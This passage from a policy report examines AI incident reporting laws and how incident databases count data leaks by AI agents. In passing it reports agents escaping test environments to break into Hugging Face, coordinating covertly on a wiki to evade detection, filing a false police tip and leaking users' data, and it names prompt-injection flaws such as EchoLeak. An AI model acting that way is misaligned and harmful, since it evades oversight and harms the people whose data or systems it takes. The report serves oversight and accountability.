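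OpenAI also said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The 2026 cases partly support compulsory reporting. A deadline might have cut OpenAI's 29-day wait in the Medicare case to a few days. But in several cases, most of the delay was the months before anyone read the transcripts, which a deadline would not have shortened. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect the false tip its model had submitted to the Philadelphia police until late September, about two months later. To reduce that kind of delay, a law would have to require developers to search their transcripts.

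Enforcement is another weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than the lowest estimate of what the computing for OpenAI's search of its own logs cost. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends relying on companies' expertise but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

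### Reporting without blame, as in aviation

A candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, helps prevent the next incident, but Hoefer warns that it "could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor". Some people therefore want AI incident reporting to copy aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially. In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky notes that Australia already collects near-misses in aviation and healthcare and argues that "the same principle should apply to AI".

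The American aviation scheme depends on several conditions. The confidential reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before sharing anything. NASA has received them since 1976, after an earlier version run by the aviation regulator failed to win enough trust. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. The reports also supplement a compulsory system, in which airlines and other operators must notify independent national investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. Those investigators have flight recorders to work from.

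AI has few of the conditions that support confidential incident reporting in aviation. Only a handful of companies develop the most powerful models, so removing the name from a report would often not hide which company filed it. The reporters would also usually be companies protecting a share price, whereas in aviation they are individuals protecting a licence. A system closer to aviation's would let engineers report directly to a neutral body. SB 53 protects some engineers who disclose serious dangers or violations, but it offers developers no immunity in exchange for reporting openly. AI also lacks an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed.

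Confidential reporting also creates a problem for data leaks that it doesn't create for aviation near-misses. A company whose credentials an agent has stolen needs to know at once, and a confidential report to a neutral body doesn't help the company unless somebody passes on the warning. A no-blame scheme for leaks would therefore have to protect developers only if they had told the victim.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses combining compulsory reporting above set thresholds with voluntary channels. A supporter of a federal database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and keep reports of near-misses and operational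 failures voluntary. She argues that this "incentivizes sharing and coordination between companies and the federal government". Under her proposal, however, reporting would probably be voluntary in all three test cases.

### Relying on developers to publish

Developers can publish accounts of incidents without waiting for legislation, and almost everything the public knows from inside the companies about the 2026 incidents came from such accounts. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic were much more detailed than a report under California's SB 53 would have been, and outside experts could examine them, which a confidential filing with the state would not have allowed.

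But a company chooses what to publish and when. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within days of identifying its agents, but by then the victim had gone to the FBI. OpenAI did not report the German wiki until outsiders had found it. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information are "subjected to greater scrutiny than those that are less cooperative".

The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear. One laboratory might learn of another's faulty test this way, but the agreement would not by itself inform an outside company whose data an agent had taken.

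### Noise and the advantage of large firms

Some objections concern the wording of the duties. Hochul complained that the original RAISE bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". A vague duty encourages companies to report everything, and regulators may then read very little of it. Spain's data protection agency, for example, investigates very few of the breaches reported to it.

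About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly written rule could produce a separate report for each one. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping reports short where the duty to report is broad, grouping less urgent events into periodic reports, and asking for detail later. That would leave the agency with less to sort through, provided it has staff who can recognise the important cases.

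The other objection is that large firms welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Fortune (2026) connected OpenAI's request for a stronger California law with the idea of a "regulatory moat". OpenAI may well have that motive, but the existing duties are a poor example of such a moat. They apply only above a very high computing threshold, the report takes a few lines, and a developer with revenue of $500 million or less faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to file. The objection would be stronger against a law that required every company running an agent to keep and search full transcripts, since Harrow would pay far more per employee for that than OpenAI.

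## What AI incident databases count and miss

California and New York will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents developers report to them, so estimates of how often AI agents leak data have to rely largely on incident databases, which collect cases from public sources. An entry is good evidence that a particular incident became public, but the totals are harder to interpret because they also depend on what journalists cover, what editors or software accept as an incident, and how often one event gets several entries.

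### Five collections and their rules

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the non-profit that runs it. Its founders found early cases by searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results, according to the database's own history. Anyone can now submit a report, and human editors review it. A report is a source, such as a news article, and one incident can have several. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, and its incident numbers have since reached at least 1846, according to its page *AI agent system developers*, which lists cases involving agents.

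The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Two years after the database's public launch, its review queue had filled with reports of risks that had not yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a separate category for these reports, called "issues".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, began the first phase of its AI incident monitor in 2023, according to OECD's *AI Incidents*. The monitor takes its cases from the news and sorts them with language models. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Harm includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of personal data can qualify as harm.

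AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, is a hand-edited collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and its case studies include both real incidents and researchers' exercises.

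| Collection | Started | Source of cases | A flaw with no known victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2018; public since 2020 | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Generally an issue |
| OECD monitor | 2023 | News articles | A hazard, by its definitions |
| AIAAIC | 2019 | Public sources chosen by editors | Can qualify as a controversy |
| MIT tracker | 2025 | AI Incident Database | Depends on the AI Incident Database |
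| MITRE ATLAS | 2020 | Researchers, companies and public reports | Can qualify as an exercise |

### How the Copilot logging flaw became incident 1218

To submit a source to the AI Incident Database, a person enters the source's address, author, date and text, and marks it as describing an incident or an issue. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They then write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and name the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

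*Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database covers the flaw that left file names out of Microsoft Copilot's audit log. Its only report is Zack Korman's article for Pistachio. In the entry's wording, the flaw "allegedly" allowed access without a log entry. The incident date is 4 July 2025, when Korman discovered the flaw, although the flaw had existed since at least August 2024. The listed harmed parties are Copilot's business customers and organisations that rely on audit logs.

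Software then assigned categories from MIT's classification, including "Privacy & Security" and "Unintentional". It also compared texts to find similar incidents, and returned a smoke alarm that stopped working and an unbalanced video game. Searching by product or company would be a better way to find other logging failures.

Atherton and McGregor's guide treats a vulnerability as an issue, not an incident, unless someone has exploited it, put a real target in credible danger, or suffered actual unauthorised access. The entry for Incident 1218 names nobody who exploited the flaw. It is older than this version of the guide, but the database had separated issues from incidents since 2022. An editor could still defend listing it as an incident, because the flaw made customers' records incomplete even if no attacker was involved.

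EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email extract data through Copilot, could do no damage until someone used it. The database holds at least two articles about it, BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but links neither to an incident. Separating flaws from incidents is sensible, but a count of incidents alone would include the logging flaw and leave out EchoLeak, which was the more direct way to steal data.

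### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the automated process in use since November 2024:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. One language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
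3. The models also classify each article. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them replaces it.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three leading articles.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The models are GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The same page gives the monitor's output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, which would be about 3,650 or 10,950 a year.

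The monitor also classified the Copilot logging flaw as an incident. The generated explanation in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* includes the statement that "no specific harm event is described as having occurred", which would normally make it a hazard. The entry lists six articles from 20 and 21 August 2025, just after Korman published. Two came from a site that reposts security news, and one of those has the same headline as another article on the list, so the six articles are not six independent confirmations.

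### A check of known cases

A search of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor in early December 2026 found the following entries for four well-documented cases:

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit-log flaw | One incident, dated 4 July 2025 | One incident, with articles from 20 August 2025 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | One incident, dated 11 July 2026 | At least ten entries, dated 20 July to 6 September 2026; two also cover other cases |
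| Three Claude tests disclosed in July | Three incidents, dated 30 July 2026 | At least two entries, dated 23 August and 1 September 2026; the first also covers other companies |
| German wiki | One incident, dated 24 May 2026 | At least three entries, dated 4 to 6 September 2026; one also covers Hugging Face |

Both collections add cases quickly once they are public. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion and nine days after the agents broke in. The AI Incident Database created its entry on 22 July, according to the Japanese version of the page, *インシデント 1604*. It created *Incident 1629* (2026) and the two other Claude entries nine days after Anthropic's disclosure.

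Most of the delay came before publication. The monitor's first entries about the German wiki have the same date as the researchers' report, 103 days after agents began posting there.

The AI Incident Database also has entries for the fourth Claude test, the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Meta's test, the Medicare portal and the agent-driven breach reported in Spain. It therefore covers the prominent cases well, but these are an easy test of its coverage because all of them had already attracted press attention.

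The search found no entry in either collection for the altered Postmark connector, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside address, though it could have missed an entry under another name. The theft does appear in a register of malicious software packages, as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published nine days after the harmful version. The AI Incident Database could reasonably leave it out, because the connector would have copied the emails whether an AI agent or an ordinary program had called it. A company checking its agents' tools for dangers would still want to know about the theft, so it needs to check security registers as well as AI incident databases.

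Incident databases do sometimes include smaller leaks. One entry describes OpenAI's agents posting ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances. Another, which has a single report, describes Meta's Muse agent giving out a seller's home address in Toronto and arranging a pickup the seller did not expect. The Toronto case resembles that of Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler whose agent emailed a customer list to the wrong Jon Marsh, except that somebody made the Toronto case public.

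### Why the databases undercount leaks by agents

If Marsh tells Harrow about the email, deletes the file and accepts an apology, no public source describes the leak, so there is nothing to submit to the AI Incident Database. The leak still meets the database's definition, because an agent disclosed real people's details. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and may underrepresent harm inside private organisations. Most leaks by office agents would be unspectacular and happen inside private organisations.

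A leak can also make the news as an ordinary hack if the victim does not realise that an AI agent broke in. That story would never reach the OECD's monitor, because Event Registry passes on only events with AI concepts attached. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have no grounds to include it either.

Regulators hold many more cases than AI incident databases do. Spain's data protection agency received 2,765 breach notifications in 2025, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breach notifications in 2025* (2026). That is more than all the numbered incidents in the AI Incident Database. If a notification form has no field for whether an AI agent was involved, the regulator cannot easily find those cases later.

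The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions to its incident monitor. The rulings and decisions would cover only the few breaches that lead to one. Adding a question about AI to the breach notification form would probably identify more cases, though an organisation can answer it only if it knows an agent was involved.

A single database entry can leave out a victim or cover many events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the parties harmed in the Hugging Face intrusion. It doesn't list the Modal customer whose program the agents took over, although one of the entry's 12 reports is about that customer. The UK institute's tests also have a single entry, although the institute identified 19 events.

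### Duplicates, demonstrations and wrong dates

The monitor has many Hugging Face entries because it adds articles to an event for only four days, and news about Hugging Face continued for weeks. According to OECD's description, later articles are likely to become a separate event. On 28 July alone, the monitor gained two entries that cover different details of the same attack, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026).

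The monitor can also combine cases that should be separate. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) puts incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into one entry. OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026) combines unrelated flaws in two products, and its explanation begins with a third product, Langflow.

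Some summaries contain serious factual errors. Willison's timeline shows that agents began posting on the German wiki in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives spring 2024. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the Hugging Face intrusion to 22 July, nine days after it ended. The software writes each summary when it adds the event, so the summary does not include corrections from later reporting. The AI Incident Database's editors, by contrast, have updated incident 1604 with notes on developments up to 25 September.

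Researchers' demonstrations also inflate the count. The monitor's explanation in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* cites Microsoft's patching of the flaw "after being exploited" as evidence that harm occurred. Public evidence showed no active exploitation when Varonis published its research. In OECD's 2024 entry on Copilot, a flaw that researchers had found is also described as a "realized" attack. The explanation of ShadowLeak in OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) is worded more carefully, describing harm that could have followed.

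Human editors avoid many of these errors, but they still have to decide what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database split Anthropic's July disclosure into three incidents because the tests had different victims and methods. Each incident has 16 reports, but the same article can be listed under all three, as WIRED's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) is, so the 48 reports probably come from far fewer articles. Atherton and McGregor also allow editors to list both a campaign and one of its parts, so even a careful count of incidents can include the same events twice.

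A shared numbering system would make the collections easier to compare. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the CVE programme for software vulnerabilities as an example. Researchers can match articles about EchoLeak and SearchLeak by their CVE numbers, but the Copilot logging flaw has none, and no equivalent numbering system exists for events such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

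### Estimating the incidents missing from both lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete lists. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If 40 per cent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40 per cent of the lake's fish.

Suppose one database lists 40 leaks by agents, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The first database has 12 of the second's 30, or 40 per cent. If its 40 leaks are also 40 per cent of all leaks, the total is 100. A common version of the formula corrects for a bias in small samples. With *a* and *b* as the sizes of the lists and *m* as the number they share, the estimate is

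(a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The estimated total is (41 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 97 leaks. The two databases together list 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different leaks, so an estimated 39 or so are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that each leak has the same chance of appearing on a list, and that being on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. AI incident databases violate both assumptions because they depend on the same news. Suppose journalists covered 100 leaks, and two databases independently picked 40 and 30 of them. The databases would share about 12, and the estimate would be about 97, close to the 100 in the news. If journalists had missed another 400 leaks, the true total would be 500, but the lists and the estimate would be the same.

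Famous cases lower the estimate further because both databases tend to list them. Suppose 20 of the 100 leaks in the news were prominent. One database listed 18 of those and 22 of the other 80, and the second listed 16 and 14. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 leaks, but they would share about 18. The estimate would fall to 66, even though journalists had covered 100.

Duplicates have the opposite effect. If 8 of the second database's 30 entries were repeats of other entries, it would list only 22 leaks, and the estimate should be 72 instead of 97. A researcher therefore has to remove duplicates before comparing the lists, which would take a lot of work with the OECD's monitor.

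A list that did not depend on the news would help far more. If a regulator knew about 50 of the 500 leaks, whether or not journalists had covered them, about 4 of those 50 would also be among the 40 in the first database, and the estimate would be 417. That is much closer to 500, but the estimate is unstable with so few matches. Three matches would give 522, and five would give 348. The regulator would also have to let researchers match individual cases, which will not be possible with California's anonymised summary.

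No choice of lists can account for leaks that nobody could detect. If Harrow deleted its transcript, the email service deleted its logs and Marsh ignored the message, the leak could not appear on any list. The method estimates only how many leaks could have been found, so its result is at best a minimum for the total.

### What the counts can show about trends and rates

The AI Incident Database has been growing faster. Incident 1218 relies on an article of 19 August 2025, the database created incident 1604 on 22 July 2026, and the numbers had reached at least 1846 by early December. If editors assign numbers in order, they added roughly 35 incidents a month until 22 July and more than 50 a month afterwards. The numbers don't show whether agents caused more harm, because journalists also paid agents much more attention after July, and editors may have had more time or better tools.

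Dates also create false trends. Anthropic did not publish the date of each incident, so the AI Incident Database used 30 July, the day of the disclosure, for all three. A chart by incident date would show all three break-ins on that day, although at least one happened in April. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still reprocessing older cases, so differences between cases before and after that date may partly reflect the new method.

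OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares fairly describe what journalists write about, but a rising share for cyberattacks could mean either more attacks or fewer stories about other subjects.

Calculating a rate also requires a measure of how much people use the technology. McGregor gives the example of autonomous cars, which can become safer per mile while more of them are on the road. For agents, the equivalent of miles would be runs or tool calls. If recorded leaks doubled while runs quadrupled, the recorded rate per run would halve. Incident databases do not have those figures, but developers do. Anthropic's wider transcript search gives a rough rate for its own tests, though not for its customers' agents.

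Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic has at least four entries for the tests it reviewed and disclosed, while a developer that never searched its transcripts could have none. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

The databases are much better at showing that a type of incident can happen and where to look next. Incident 1629 lists the testing company Irregular as a deployer, so another of Irregular's clients could find the case and check its own tests for the same fault. An investigator who wants to know the cause of a leak has to go back to the original sources, because a 500-character description has little room for the tool and reasoning records that Ezell and colleagues consider important for analysing an agent's mistakes.

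McGregor thinks researchers can eventually estimate current trends from incident data, but calls the task "super hard". To do this for leaks by agents, they would at least need to keep the same sources and inclusion rules over time, remove duplicates, date each leak by when it happened instead of when it was disclosed, and get data on how much people use agents.
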